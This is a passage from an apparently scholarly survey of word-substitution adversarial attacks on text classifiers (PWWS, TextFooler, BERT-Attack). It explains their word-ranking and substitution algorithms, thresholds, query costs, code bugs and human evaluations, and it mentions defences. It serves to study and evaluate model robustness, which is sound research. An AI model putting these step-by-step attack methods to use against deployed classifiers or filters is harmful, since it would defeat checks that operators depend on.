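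Ren and colleagues also tested whether texts altered to fool one CNN would fool three other networks. PWWS texts transferred slightly less well than the baselines' texts to two of the three, but they contained far fewer changes. When every attack replaced 10% of the words, the PWWS texts transferred best.

### Why topic classifiers resisted more

Average accuracy fell by about 82 points on IMDB (two labels), 34 on AG News (four) and 39 on Yahoo! Answers (ten). Ren and colleagues note that the attack is less effective on tasks with several classes but do not explain why. The number of classes cannot be the whole reason, since accuracy fell slightly more on the ten-label task than on the four-label one.

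Extra labels could make an attack harder or easier. With two labels, the attacker only has to push confidence in the correct one below 50%, whereas with four, the correct label can still be the prediction at just over 25%. But an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, and a ten-label task has nine of them. In one Yahoo! example, the LSTM's confidence in its original answer was 10.04%, barely above the 10% of an even split, so a tiny change was enough to alter the answer. When confidences are that close together, the saliency weights are nearly equal.

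Text length may explain more, as Alzantot and colleagues suggested for their own attack. IMDB reviews are several times as long as AG News articles. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) give an average of 38.57 words for AG News. Ren and colleagues give 278.6, which is probably a mistake. Replacing 16.76% of the words in a 38.57-word article means changing six or seven, while 3.81% of an average IMDB review is eight or more. The attack therefore changed fewer words in the news articles, despite the higher percentage.

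The vocabulary probably matters too. Reviewers often express their opinions with adjectives such as "great" and "funny", which have many synonyms. The topic of a news story depends more on names and technical terms, and WordNet has few of either. Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, found that WordNet provided only three or four substitutes per word on average, and none for "pie". A report that names two football teams and their league may still be recognizably about sport after the attacker has replaced everything else. Neither paper tested this explanation.

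### What the human evaluation measured

Ren and colleagues asked six workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to classify three groups of texts, each a mixture of 100 originals and their 100 altered versions. The workers also rated, from 1 to 5, how likely it was that a machine had modified each text.

| Texts | Network's accuracy, original / altered | People's accuracy, original / altered | Suspicion rating, original / altered |
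|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, word CNN | 99% / 22% | 98% / 93% | 1.80 / 2.50 |
| IMDB, two-way LSTM | 86% / 12% | 93% / 88% | 1.70 / 2.08 |
| AG News, character CNN | 81% / 69% | 63.9% / 58% | 2.62 / 2.89 |

People's accuracy fell by five or six points in each group, far less than the networks' accuracy did on the film reviews. The news result is harder to interpret because the workers misclassified more than a third of the unaltered articles and most of the attacks failed, with the network still classifying 69 of the 100 altered articles correctly.

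Ren and colleagues also did not ask raters whether the altered text meant the same as the original. They used the suspicion rating to judge similarity, but a fluent sentence can seem unsuspicious even if its meaning has changed. Later human checks were less favourable. Zang and colleagues report that people gave the original label to 72% of the sentences with which PWWS had fooled an LSTM, compared with 90% of unaltered sentences.

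### Wrong senses and changed facts

In the three-word example, "petty" is a synonym of "little" in the sense of "trivial", which is not what the reviewer meant. PWWS selects such synonyms because it puts the synonyms for all of a word's senses into one set.

To see how often this happens, Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 texts that PWWS had used to fool a BERT classifier on AG News. A program identified the sense of each original word and compared it with the substitute. Of 26,600 replacements, 20.2% matched the sense and 75.4% were synonyms for a different sense. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word, which usually made the sentence ungrammatical. A slightly different count found similar shares of matching senses for BERT (16.2%) and for the kinds of network that Ren and colleagues had attacked, a CNN (16.8%) and an LSTM (15.7%). These figures are approximate because software that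 identifies word senses makes mistakes, but the examples support them. The headline "Ky. Company Wins Grant to Study Peptides" became "Ky. Company profits yield to bailiwick Peptides". Another article said that a scientist had analysed a poisoned politician's blood, and PWWS changed "blood" to "lineage".

The selection rule probably makes the problem worse. PWWS keeps whichever synonym lowers the model's confidence the most, and a word that doesn't fit the context is more likely to do that than a close equivalent.

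No later step in the attack removes such words. Ren and colleagues define an adversarial example as one whose change stays below a limit $\epsilon$, but their algorithm enforces no limit on the number of replacements or the similarity of the two texts. *A Modified Word Saliency-Based Adversarial Attack on Text Classification Models* (2024) adds a constraint on semantic consistency and uses contextual embeddings, which represent a word differently depending on the words around it. Chiang and Lee found that the Universal Sentence Encoder gave about the same scores to substitutes with the right sense and the wrong one, so a standard sentence-similarity threshold would not be enough. They recommend identifying the word's sense first and using only synonyms for that sense.

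The entity rule can change the facts even when the sentence remains fluent, though Ren and colleagues describe its effect on meaning as slight. One IMDB reviewer wrote "i gave this movie 1/10! cause that was the lowest". PWWS replaced "1/10" with "7", and the CNN then classified the review as positive with 90% confidence. The rest of the text is still clearly negative, so a reader would probably keep the label. But a rating is good evidence of a reviewer's opinion, so it is not obviously unreasonable for a classifier to respond to it. In a news article, replacing one country or politician with another would make the report false, even if its topic stayed the same.

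Words that don't fit their context also make an attack easier to detect. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which still treats PWWS as a threat, uses a language model pre-trained to spot replaced tokens. It masks the most suspicious tokens and queries the classifier twice, once with the text as received and once with the masked version. If the confidence in the predicted label changes sharply, it flags the text as an attack.

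## The TextFooler attack on fine-tuned BERT

Jin and colleagues published TextFooler in July 2019, the same month as PWWS. It filters candidate words by word similarity, part of speech and sentence similarity before trying them on the model, whereas PWWS never checks whether a synonym suits the sentence. TextFooler was one of the first attacks on a fine-tuned BERT. Jin and colleagues knew of almost no earlier work attacking BERT on text classification.

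TextFooler was designed to produce altered texts that fool the model but keep their original meaning, read naturally, and still get the original label from people. Its filters approximately enforce meaning and naturalness, but the algorithm doesn't check whether people would still give the original label.

### Ranking the words

The attack deletes each word in turn and records the fall in confidence, as in the six-word example. If the deletion changes the model's answer from the correct label $Y$ to some other label $\bar{Y}$, TextFooler adds a second term:

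$$I_{w_i} = \begin{cases} F_Y(X) - F_Y(X \setminus w_i) & \text{if the label stays the same} \\[4pt] \big[F_Y(X) - F_Y(X \setminus w_i)\big] + \big[F_{\bar{Y}}(X \setminus w_i) - F_{\bar{Y}}(X)\big] & \text{if the label changes to } \bar{Y} \end{cases}$$

The second term is the rise in confidence in the new label. With only two labels, this term never affects the ranking. A deletion that flips the label must push confidence in the correct label below 50%, so even without this term, it causes a larger fall in that confidence than any deletion that doesn't flip the label.

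With three or more labels, the extra term added when a deletion flips the label can change how words are ranked. Suppose a news classifier gives "business" 50%, "world" 30% and "sport" 20%. Deleting one word changes these to 40%, 41% and 19%. This flips the label, so the word scores 0.10 for the drop in "business" plus 0.11 for the rise in "world", or 0.21. Deleting another word changes them to 35%, 33% and 32%, which scores only 0.15 because "business" still leads. The first word ranks higher even though deleting it lowers "business" by less.

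The attack then skips all stop words, such as "the" and "when", to avoid breaking the grammar. The stop-word list in TextAttack, which comes from Jin and colleagues' released code, also includes "not", "never", "no" and "without", so the attack can't replace the most common negations. The list doesn't include "hardly", however, and in one run printed in Morris and colleagues' re-evaluation, TextFooler changed the description of a film from "hardly memorable" to "just memorable". BERT's prediction changed from 84% negative to 99.8% positive.

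### Choosing a replacement

TextFooler takes the remaining words in order of importance and does the following for each:

1. It looks up the 50 nearest words in the counter-fitted embeddings and discards any below a minimum cosine similarity.
2. It keeps only candidates with the same part of speech as the original word.
3. It puts each candidate into the text, compares the result with the earlier text using the Universal Sentence Encoder, and discards candidates that score below a threshold.
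4. It sends the surviving versions to the model. If any of them changes the label, it keeps the one most similar to the original text and stops.
5. If none does, it keeps the candidate that lowers confidence in the correct label the most, provided that at least one lowers it, and moves on to the next word.

If it runs out of words, the attack has failed.

For each word it replaces, PWWS picks the synonym that most lowers the model's confidence in the correct label. TextFooler does the same until at least one substitute changes the model's prediction, and then picks the one of these that changes the meaning least. The attack ends there, so the preference for preserving meaning affects only the last word replaced. In a successful attack with ten replacements, TextFooler chose the first nine for how much they lowered the model's confidence. Unlike PWWS, TextFooler tests each substitute in the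 text with the earlier replacements already made.

Jin and colleagues say step 3 compares each new version with the original text, but their pseudocode and TextAttack's code both compare it with the previous version. A text can therefore drift far from the original through small changes that each pass the check.

### One sentence step by step

One of the paper's examples of an attack on BERT comes from SNLI. The premise is "A child with wet hair is holding a butterfly decorated beach ball", and the hypothesis is "The child is at the beach". The correct answer is "neutral", since people can hold beach balls anywhere.

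TextFooler changes only the hypothesis. It queries BERT once with the original and six more times, each with a different word deleted. "The" (twice), "is" and "at" are stop words, which leaves "child" and "beach" as candidates for replacement. The paper doesn't give their importance scores, so either could have ranked first.

The result was "The youngster is at the shore", and BERT gave a wrong answer. The attack stops as soon as the label changes, so none of the candidates for the first word that passed the filters can have changed it. TextFooler therefore kept the one that most reduced BERT's confidence in the correct label. For the second word, the last it could try, at least one candidate did change the label, and TextFooler chose the one of these that kept the sentence closest to the original.

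The whole attack took at most 107 queries, with at most 50 candidates for each of the two words. The average for BERT on SNLI was 60 queries. This example is favorable to the attack because both substitutes are close synonyms and a reader would still answer "neutral". In another SNLI example from the paper, "band uniforms" became "band garment", which is understandable but ungrammatical.

### Results on seven datasets

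Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test examples from each of seven datasets. They trained a CNN, an LSTM and BERT for the five classification datasets. They used BERT and two older sentence-pair networks, InferSent and ESIM, for the two entailment datasets.

Three of the datasets have not come up in detail so far. Yelp consists of customer reviews labelled positive or negative. Fake News consists of long articles that the model must label as real or fake. MultiNLI is an entailment dataset like SNLI, but with sentences from transcribed speech, fiction and government reports, and it has two test sets. These are the results for BERT, with success rates calculated from the two accuracies:

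| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy before | After-attack accuracy | Attack success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR film reviews | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 86.6% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB film reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 85.0% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 93.2% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 86.7% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake News | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 80.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
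| SNLI | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 95.5% | 18.5% | 60 |
| MultiNLI, matched | 11 | 85.1% | 9.6% | 88.7% | 15.2% | 78 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 12 | 82.1% | 8.3% | 89.9% | 14.6% | 86 |

(In the running text of the paper, the Yelp accuracies are 95.6% and 6.8%. The difference is too small to matter.)

BERT did worse under attack than random guessing on every dataset. Guessing would correctly label half of the film reviews and a third of the SNLI pairs. Accuracy can fall below chance because the attacker keeps trying until the model errs.

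On classification, BERT was still more robust than the older networks. Its accuracy on IMDB after the attack was 13.6%, compared with 0.3% for the LSTM and 0.0% for the CNN. The attack had to change 6.1% of the words for BERT, compared with 5.1% for the LSTM and 3.5% for the CNN, and it needed about twice as many queries. On SNLI, BERT was more accurate than InferSent and ESIM before the attack, but its accuracy afterward was 4.0%, between InferSent's 3.5% and ESIM's 5.1%.

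Alzantot and colleagues attributed their genetic attack's lower success on SNLI than on IMDB to SNLI's shorter texts. TextFooler did better against BERT on SNLI, so short texts are not necessarily hard to attack. TextFooler does not limit the number of words it changes, and changing one noun can be enough to affect whether one sentence follows from another.

On the Fake News dataset, the attack easily made BERT and the other models label real articles as fake, but making them label fake articles as real was much harder. Jin and colleagues say only that this fits intuition. One possible reason is that a few odd words can make a real article look unreliable, while a fake article may contain many suspicious signs, all of which the attacker would have to remove.

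Jin and colleagues also compared TextFooler with the published results of earlier attacks. Against an LSTM on IMDB, it succeeded on 99.7% of reviews, more than the genetic attack or the white-box version of TextBugger, and it changed fewer words than both. But each team had trained its own LSTM, and TextFooler's looser constraints explain its lead over the genetic attack.

### What the sentence-similarity filter does

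To measure the effect of the sentence filter, Jin and colleagues ran the attack on BERT again without it.

| Dataset | After-attack accuracy, with / without filter | Words changed | Queries | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 11.5% / 6.2% | 16.7% / 14.8% | 166 / 131 | 0.65 / 0.58 |
| IMDB | 13.6% / 11.2% | 6.1% / 4.0% | 1,134 / 884 | 0.86 / 0.82 |
| SNLI | 4.0% / 3.6% | 18.5% / 18.3% | 60 / 57 | 0.45 / 0.44 |
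| MultiNLI, matched | 9.6% / 7.9% | 15.2% / 14.5% | 78 / 70 | 0.57 / 0.56 |

The filter made the attack slightly harder in every case, but it never raised accuracy under attack by more than about five points. Its benefit is clearer in individual sentences. In a review that called some animated faces "very expressive", TextFooler replaced "expressive" with "affective" when the filter was on and "diction" when it was off. In "melrose place", it replaced "place" with "spot" when the filter was on and "mise" when it was off. The filtered choices are less absurd, although "melrose spot" loses the reference to the television series Melrose Place.

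The filter had almost no effect on SNLI. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the Universal Sentence Encoder being less sensitive to changes of meaning in short sentences. The reason may be simpler, since TextAttack's version skips the check for texts under 15 words and the average SNLI hypothesis has eight. If the original code did the same, the filter did not apply to most of that dataset.

The code also contained a mistake that made the filter stricter. According to the comments in TextAttack, Jin and colleagues meant to require an angular similarity of at least 0.5 but forgot to divide the angle by $\pi$:

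$$\text{intended: } 1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi} \ge 0.5 \;\Rightarrow\; \theta \le 90^\circ \qquad\qquad \text{actual: } 1 - \theta \ge 0.5 \;\Rightarrow\; \theta \le 0.5 \text{ radians} \approx 29^\circ$$

The intended rule would have accepted nearly every altered text, because the embeddings of two unrelated sentences are about 90 degrees apart. TextAttack reproduces the actual rule, which is why its threshold is 0.841. The mistake may also affect the similarity column above. If the same formula produced those scores, MR's 0.65 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.94, and the altered texts were closer to the originals than they appear in the table.

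Jin and colleagues found that the similarity scores closely followed the share of words changed, with $r^2$ values of 0.94 for classification and 0.97 for entailment. They took this as support for both measures. It also means that the similarity score adds little information about meaning beyond a count of the changed words.

### The human evaluation

Jin and colleagues had people judge 100 altered MR sentences and 100 altered SNLI pairs. The MR sentences had fooled the LSTM, so only the SNLI pairs came from attacks on BERT. Two university-educated native English speakers did each task after passing a trial batch.

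| Question | MR (LSTM) | SNLI (BERT) |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar of the originals, from 1 to 5 | 4.22 | 4.50 |
| Grammar of the altered texts, from 1 to 5 | 4.01 | 4.27 |
| Same label for original and altered text | 92% | 85% |
| Similarity in meaning, from 0 to 1 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

For the last row, judges called each pair similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0).

An agreement of 85% means that people also changed their answer for about one SNLI pair in seven, and BERT may have been right to change its answer for those pairs. Discounting 15% of the successful attacks would lower the success rate on SNLI from 95.5% to about 81% and raise BERT's after-attack accuracy from 4% to about 17%. The attack would still cause a large drop in accuracy, and the correction is probably too big, because people can also give different answers to the same unaltered pair.

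The evaluation left out all the long documents and AG News, where the attack changed the largest share of words. The similarity question was also lenient, because two sentences can be "similar" even if one word reverses their meaning. Later studies that asked directly whether the changes preserved the meaning got much lower ratings.

### Three kinds of error

Jin and colleagues described three ways in which their own examples go wrong.

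Some of TextFooler's replacements match the wrong sense of the original word. For example, it changed "One man shows the ransom money to the other" to "One man testify the ransom money to the other". "Show" and "testify" are related when the subject is evidence, but not when someone is showing money to another person. Counter-fitted embeddings give each word one vector for all its senses, so they don't distinguish these uses. PWWS has the same problem with WordNet.

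Some substitutions produce bad grammar. TextFooler changed "A man with headphones is biking" to "A man with headphones is motorcycle". Jin and colleagues point out that "biking" can be a noun as well as a verb, which would let the substitution past the part-of-speech filter. In TextAttack's version, the filter allows a noun to replace a verb even if the verb can't also be a noun. The "testify" sentence is also ungrammatical because the filter checks that both words are verbs but not that they have the same ending.

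Replacing a word can change the correct answer. Suppose the premise is "a kid with red hat is running" and the hypothesis is "a kid is running". The hypothesis follows from the premise. If the attack replaces "kid" with "girl" in the hypothesis, the correct answer becomes "neutral", because the kid may be a boy. A model that answers "neutral" is right, but the attack counts this as a success.

The last error is the hardest to filter out, because whether a substitution is harmless depends on the task. Replacing "kid" with "girl" in a film review would rarely affect its sentiment. A check on word or sentence similarity does not account for this difference between tasks, which probably helps explain why SNLI had both the highest attack success rate and the lower label agreement.

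### A threshold of 0.7 or 0.5

In the paper, Jin and colleagues report setting the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its substitute to 0.7, but according to a comment in TextAttack, the released code and some test results indicate 0.5. Later accounts also use 0.5, including *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021). A minimum of 0.7 allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees between the two word vectors, while 0.5 allows up to 60.

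TextAttack's results with 0.5 are mostly close to the published ones, as Morris and colleagues reported when they introduced the library:

| BERT on | Success in the original paper | Success with TextAttack |
|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.6% | 88.7% |
| IMDB | 85.0% | 100% |
| SNLI | 95.5% | 96.3% |
| AG News | 86.7% | 79.5% |

The IMDB figure comes from only 100 reviews, and the two teams attacked separately fine-tuned copies of BERT, so some differences are expected.

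The threshold matters because word similarity limits this kind of attack more than the other constraints do. Morris and colleagues showed this by removing one constraint at a time from their stricter version of TextFooler, which required a word similarity of 0.9, a sentence similarity of 0.98 and a clean result from a grammar checker. With all three constraints, its success rate on MR was 10.6%. The rate rose to 11.6% without the grammar checker, 28.7% without the sentence-similarity threshold and 52.9% without the word-similarity threshold. On Yelp, removing the word-similarity threshold raised the success rate from 5.3% to 74.6%.

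Someone who implements TextFooler from the paper, with a threshold of 0.7, will therefore have a weaker attack than someone who uses the code. A defence tested against the weaker version would look better than it is, and so would a new attack compared with it. None of these studies ran the attack at 0.7, so the size of the gap is unknown.

Comparisons with other attacks have a similar problem, because many of them don't limit word similarity. In Hauser and colleagues' tests on AG News, TextFooler succeeded against BERT on 85.0% of articles and PWWS on 64.9%. When PWWS also had to meet a minimum word similarity of 0.5, its success rate fell to 16.4%. On Yelp reviews of under 80 words, PWWS succeeded slightly more often than TextFooler without the limit (92.2% to 90.5%) and far less often with it (33.3%). These results don't show that TextFooler's substitutes are better by the same margin,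 because the limit is measured in the embeddings that TextFooler takes its candidates from, and good WordNet synonyms, which PWWS uses, can lie far apart in those embeddings.

### What the paper concluded about BERT

"Is BERT Really Robust?" (Jin et al., 2019) concluded that BERT is not robust. BERT seemed robust compared with older networks, but the attack still cut its accuracy by a factor of about 5 to 7 on classification and 9 to 22 on entailment, which Jin and colleagues called unprecedented. (Their own tables give a factor of nearly 15 for Yelp, a classification dataset.) They suggested that models rely on a few influential words in each text, since the attack lost most of its power when it picked words at random, and they cited earlier work that had found BERT using statistical cues of this kind. Retraining BERT on the altered texts made it somewhat harder to fool, which made them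 hopeful about a remedy, but Morris and colleagues later found no significant benefit.

The results support the claim that a patient attacker could make the BERT of 2019 fail on most inputs. They are weaker evidence of how often BERT fails on harmless rewording, because the attack searches many candidates for the worst one and some of its substitutes change the meaning.

### TextFooler as a standard test

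TextFooler is easy to run, which has helped keep it in use. The first example on TextAttack's download page is a single command that runs TextFooler against a fine-tuned BERT. Researchers now use the attack mostly to test defences and new kinds of model.

Wang and colleagues included TextFooler and TextBugger in their 2025 tests of a defence. TextFooler lowered an undefended BERT's accuracy from 92.1% to 6.3% on film-review sentences (SST2) and from 85.6% to 5.4% on MR. PWWS left accuracy at 13.8% on SST2 and 13.2% on MR. BERT did better at telling subjective sentences from objective ones, with 25.3% accuracy under attack. A fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5, a newer type of model that generates text, did no better than BERT on SST2, falling from 93.5% to 5.7%. However, the tests covered only models with under a billion parameters. Wang and colleagues chose older attacks partly because TextAttack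 offers little support for methods published after 2021.

*ZeroGAR* (2026) is a benchmark for models that classify linked items, such as documents in a network. In its main text attack, a large language model rewrites the text, but the rewrites can be too noticeable. The benchmark therefore uses TextFooler, which makes subtler changes, as its primary word-level attack. PWWS is among the alternatives.

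The most informative recent test checks the altered texts as well as the model. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionRobust*, attacked Jev, a model that picks from a list of options or gives a score instead of writing an answer. They counted a success as label-consistent only if two other language models, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both still gave the correct answer to the altered input. These are TextFooler's results on three of the tasks:

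| Task | Success rate | Label-consistent success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences (SST-2) | 30.6% | 12.2% |
| Knowledge questions (MMLU) | 83.8% | 6.9% |
| Choosing the relevant passage (NevIR) | 95.9% | 4.1% |

On sentiment, Jev resisted the attack far better than the fine-tuned BERT that Wang and colleagues tested, which TextFooler fooled 93% of the time. On the other two tasks, the attack's success rate is very high before the check, which removes more than nine-tenths of the successes. A knowledge question can depend on one exact term, and replacing that term with a near-synonym may leave the question with no correct answer. The check may remove too many successes, because an altered question also fails it if one of the two models would have got the original wrong.

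However, Jev is not robust in general. The Charmer attack, which edits single characters, succeeded on 94.9% of the sentiment examples, and on 59.2% after the check. It used an average of 5,756 queries per example over four datasets, compared with 329 for TextFooler.

*RL-ATTACK* (2026), which trains an attacker by trial and error, points out that TextFooler and similar methods take their candidates from outside sources such as word embeddings and are not optimized for the weaknesses of a particular target. TextFooler would use the same 50 neighbours of "child" as candidates whichever model it was attacking.

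## The BERT-Attack method of proposing substitutes with a language model

TextFooler also uses the same 50 neighbours of "child" whatever sentence the word appears in. BERT-Attack instead uses a masked language model to find words that fit at that point in the text. Li, Ma and colleagues published the method in *BERT-ATTACK* in April 2020. It uses the original pre-trained BERT to propose substitutes for attacking a fine-tuned copy. Two related attacks from the same year, BAE and CLARE, insert words as well as replacing them.

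### How the attack works

The attack first ranks the words by importance. To score each word, it replaces the word with a mask token instead of deleting it, then measures how much the correct label's logit falls. The logit is the raw score that the model later converts into a confidence. For most datasets, the attack considers at most the top 40% of the words, as TextAttack's version does.

The attack then runs the original BERT once over the whole text, with nothing masked. At every position, BERT gives a probability to each entry in its vocabulary, and the attack saves the $K$ most probable entries as candidates, with $K$ set to 48. Because this pass comes before any replacement, the candidates for the fifth word to be replaced suit the original text, not the version with four words already changed.

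The attack starts with the most important word, discards any stop words among the candidate substitutes, and tries the rest on the target model. The search is greedy, like TextFooler's, but it saves queries by stopping at the first candidate that changes the label instead of looking for the successful one closest to the original.

BERT-Attack has no part-of-speech filter and sets no minimum similarity between a word and its substitute. Li, Ma and colleagues considered such checks slow and expected BERT's use of context to make them unnecessary.

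### Why the word stays visible

BERT-Attack leaves the target word visible when BERT predicts substitutes, although masked language models normally predict hidden words. This makes BERT more likely to predict related words. Li, Ma and colleagues give the example "I like the cat". If the attacker masks "cat", the rest of the sentence doesn't indicate that the word was "cat", and "dog" fits just as well. Leaving the word visible also saves time, because masking would need a separate pass for each word.

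BERT-Attack took the idea for its method from *BERT-based Lexical Substitution* (Zhou, Ge and colleagues, 2019), which compares masking a word with leaving it visible in a sentence about wine that is "too strong to drink". With "strong" masked, BERT proposed "hot", "thick", "sweet" and "much". With the word visible, it proposed "stronger", "strongly", "hard" and "much". The second list is closer in meaning but mostly ungrammatical.

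When the word is left visible, BERT assigns it about 99.99% of the probability, so the ranking of the other candidates depends on the remaining 0.01% and is unreliable. On a standard test of word substitution, Zhou and colleagues found at least one valid substitute among BERT's top 50 proposals in 90.3% of cases with the word visible and 79.5% with it masked. But the top-ranked proposal was valid in only 9.2% of cases with the word visible and 5.7% with it masked. Their solution, which BERT-Attack does not use, was to hide the word partially by setting 30% of its embedding to zero. This produced "powerful" and "potent" in the wine example.

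An attack therefore usually has some good candidates among many bad ones, and it picks the one that fools the target. Chiang and Lee counted the good ones more strictly, using words that TextFooler had replaced in AG News articles. Of BERT's top 30 candidates, an average of 0.14 were WordNet synonyms in the right sense when the word was visible, and 0.08 when it was masked. Counter-fitted embeddings did little better, at 0.22. A word can be an acceptable substitute without being listed in WordNet, but most of the other candidates were simply unrelated. (Chiang and Lee say that BERT-Attack masks the word and BAE leaves it visible. The original papers describe the reverse.)

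### Words that BERT splits into pieces

BERT makes a separate prediction for each token, so it can't directly propose a substitute for a word that it splits into several. For a word of $t$ pieces, BERT-Attack takes the top $K$ candidates for each piece, which gives $K^t$ combinations. It joins each combination into a word and ranks the results by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a language model finds a sequence. If the pieces have probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_t$, then:

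$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_t)^{-1/t}$$

The attack keeps the $K$ combinations with the lowest perplexity.

Suppose BERT splits "lower" into "low" and "er", and $K$ is 2. For the first piece it proposes "high" (0.5) and "slow" (0.2), and for the second "er" (0.4) and "ly" (0.1). These numbers are invented. There are $2^2 = 4$ combinations:

| Combination | Probabilities | Perplexity |
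|---|---|---|
| higher | 0.5, 0.4 | 2.2 |
| slower | 0.2, 0.4 | 3.5 |
| highly | 0.5, 0.1 | 4.5 |
| slowly | 0.2, 0.1 | 7.1 |

The attack keeps "higher" and "slower" and tries them on the target. The first is the opposite of the original word.

With $K$ at 48, a word of two pieces has 2,304 combinations and a word of three has 110,592, so some software tries fewer. OpenAttack, another text-attack library, uses only the top four candidates for each piece and scores at most 24 combinations. TextAttack now uses 8 candidates per word by default instead of 48, to limit running time.

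TextAttack's code also contains a mistake. It sorts the combinations by perplexity, but then discards the sorted list and takes the first ones it generated. Nearly all of those begin with BERT's top prediction for the first piece, which is usually the original piece. The library's results may therefore differ from the published method's whenever an attacked word has several pieces.

Li, Ma and colleagues measured the benefit of this step by running the attack without it, skipping every word that BERT splits. Without the step, after-attack accuracy rose from 5.1% to 7.1% on Yelp and from 11.9% to 14.7% on MultiNLI premises. The effect is modest, presumably because BERT keeps most common words whole.

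### Results beside TextFooler

Li, Ma and colleagues attacked fine-tuned BERT models on 1,000 test examples per dataset and compared the results with those published for TextFooler. For entailment, they attacked the hypothesis and the premise separately. Each cell after the second column gives BERT-Attack first and TextFooler second:

| Dataset | Accuracy before | After-attack accuracy | Words changed | Queries | Similarity |
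|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake News | 97.8% | 15.5% / 19.3% | 1.1% / 11.7% | 1,558 / 4,403 | 0.81 / 0.76 |
| Yelp | 95.6% | 5.1% / 6.6% | 4.1% / 12.8% | 273 / 743 | 0.77 / 0.74 |
| IMDB | 90.9% | 11.4% / 13.6% | 4.4% / 6.1% | 454 / 1,134 | 0.86 / 0.86 |
| AG News | 94.2% | 10.6% / 12.5% | 15.4% / 22.0% | 213 / 357 | 0.63 / 0.57 |
| SNLI, hypothesis | 89.4% | 7.4% / 4.0% | 12.4% / 18.5% | 16 / 60 | 0.40 / 0.45 |
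| SNLI, premise | 89.4% | 16.1% / 20.8% | 9.3% / 33.4% | 30 / 142 | 0.55 / 0.54 |
| MultiNLI matched, hypothesis | 85.1% | 7.9% / 9.6% | 8.8% / 15.2% | 19 / 78 | 0.55 / 0.57 |
| MultiNLI matched, premise | 85.1% | 11.9% / 25.3% | 7.9% / 26.5% | 44 / 152 | 0.68 / 0.65 |

BERT-Attack lowered accuracy slightly more than TextFooler on the four classification datasets, and it had a larger advantage in changing fewer words and making fewer queries. In a Fake News article of average length (885 words), it changed about 10 words, while TextFooler changed about 100. Attacking an IMDB review took 16.0 seconds, compared with 42.4 for TextFooler and 2,582 for the genetic attack.

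TextFooler did better than BERT-Attack on SNLI hypotheses, which average eight words. Li, Ma and colleagues suggest that a short sentence gives BERT too little context to propose good substitutes, and that an attacker could combine their method with synonym lists. BERT-Attack did better on the premises in both entailment datasets, which are about twice as long as the hypotheses.

The method also works against models other than the standard-sized BERT. On IMDB, it lowered a larger BERT's accuracy from 98.2% to 12.4% and an LSTM's from 89.8% to 10.2%.

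These comparisons favour BERT-Attack because its constraints were looser. Its author told the developers of TextAttack that the minimum cosine similarity between the original and altered texts was 0.4 to 0.7 for datasets like IMDB, but only 0 to 0.2 for datasets like MultiNLI. The author also described applying this filter only after generating all the altered texts, so it did not guide the choice of words.

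### The human evaluation

Li, Ma and colleagues gave three judges 100 original and 100 altered texts from each of two datasets, in mixed order. The judges labelled each text by majority vote and scored its meaning and grammar.

| Texts | Accuracy, original / altered | Semantic score, original / altered | Grammar score, original / altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.91 / 0.85 | 4.1 / 3.9 | 3.9 / 3.7 |
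| MultiNLI | 0.90 / 0.70 | 3.9 / 3.7 | 4.0 / 3.6 |

On MultiNLI, people disagreed with the supposedly correct label for 30% of the altered pairs, compared with 10% of the originals. Discounting 20% to 30% of the successes, by the same reasoning as for TextFooler on SNLI, would lower the attack's success rate on the hypotheses from 91% to between about 63% and 73%, which would still be a serious weakness in the model.

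Li, Ma and colleagues say the drop occurs because the two sentences in a pair share many words, and changing those words makes the task hard for people. This explanation does not make the examples valid, since an adversarial example is supposed to leave the correct answer clear. In one of their examples, the attack changed the premise "Some rooms have balconies" to "Many rooms have balconies", and the hypothesis said that all of the rooms have them. The official label is "contradiction", and BERT changed its answer to "neutral". Strictly speaking, neither "some" nor "many" rules out "all", so "neutral" is defensible for both versions.

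The semantic scores fell by only 0.2, but they probably don't measure whether the substitutions preserved the meaning. The original texts also scored about 4, when a text compared with itself should get full marks. The judges may have scored how much sense each text made. In Hauser and colleagues' later study, people who saw the changed words highlighted rated BERT-Attack's and BAE's substitutions much lower.

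### Why a fitting word can be an antonym

Masked language models, like ordinary word embeddings, have trouble distinguishing antonyms because opposites appear in similar contexts. After "the food was", both "good" and "bad" are fluent and grammatical. An attack that replaces one with the other will probably change a sentiment classifier's answer, but the new answer will be correct because the meaning has changed. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) cites studies which found that BERT captures antonymy only to a limited extent and does not seem to handle negation.

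Li, Ma and colleagues use counter-fitted embeddings to remove antonyms, but only for sentiment classification. The attack has no such filter for entailment, where an antonym can easily reverse the correct answer. For example, if the premise is "A man is sleeping", replacing "asleep" with "awake" in the hypothesis turns an entailment into a contradiction. Li, Ma and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that some candidates are antonyms or irrelevant words.

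Later software does not always apply the filter either. OpenAttack switches it off by default, and TextAttack's version does not include it. A success rate measured on film reviews with either library may therefore count reviews in which the attack reversed the opinion.

A sentence-similarity threshold does not filter out antonyms, because Chiang and Lee found that the Universal Sentence Encoder scores them about the same as synonyms. Similarity in the counter-fitted embeddings separated antonyms from correct synonyms with a score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. But requiring a minimum word similarity also removes many of the attack's successes. When Hauser and colleagues required a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, BERT-Attack's success rate fell from 79.4% to 20.7% on AG News and from 93.5% to 49.5% on Yelp.

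### BAE

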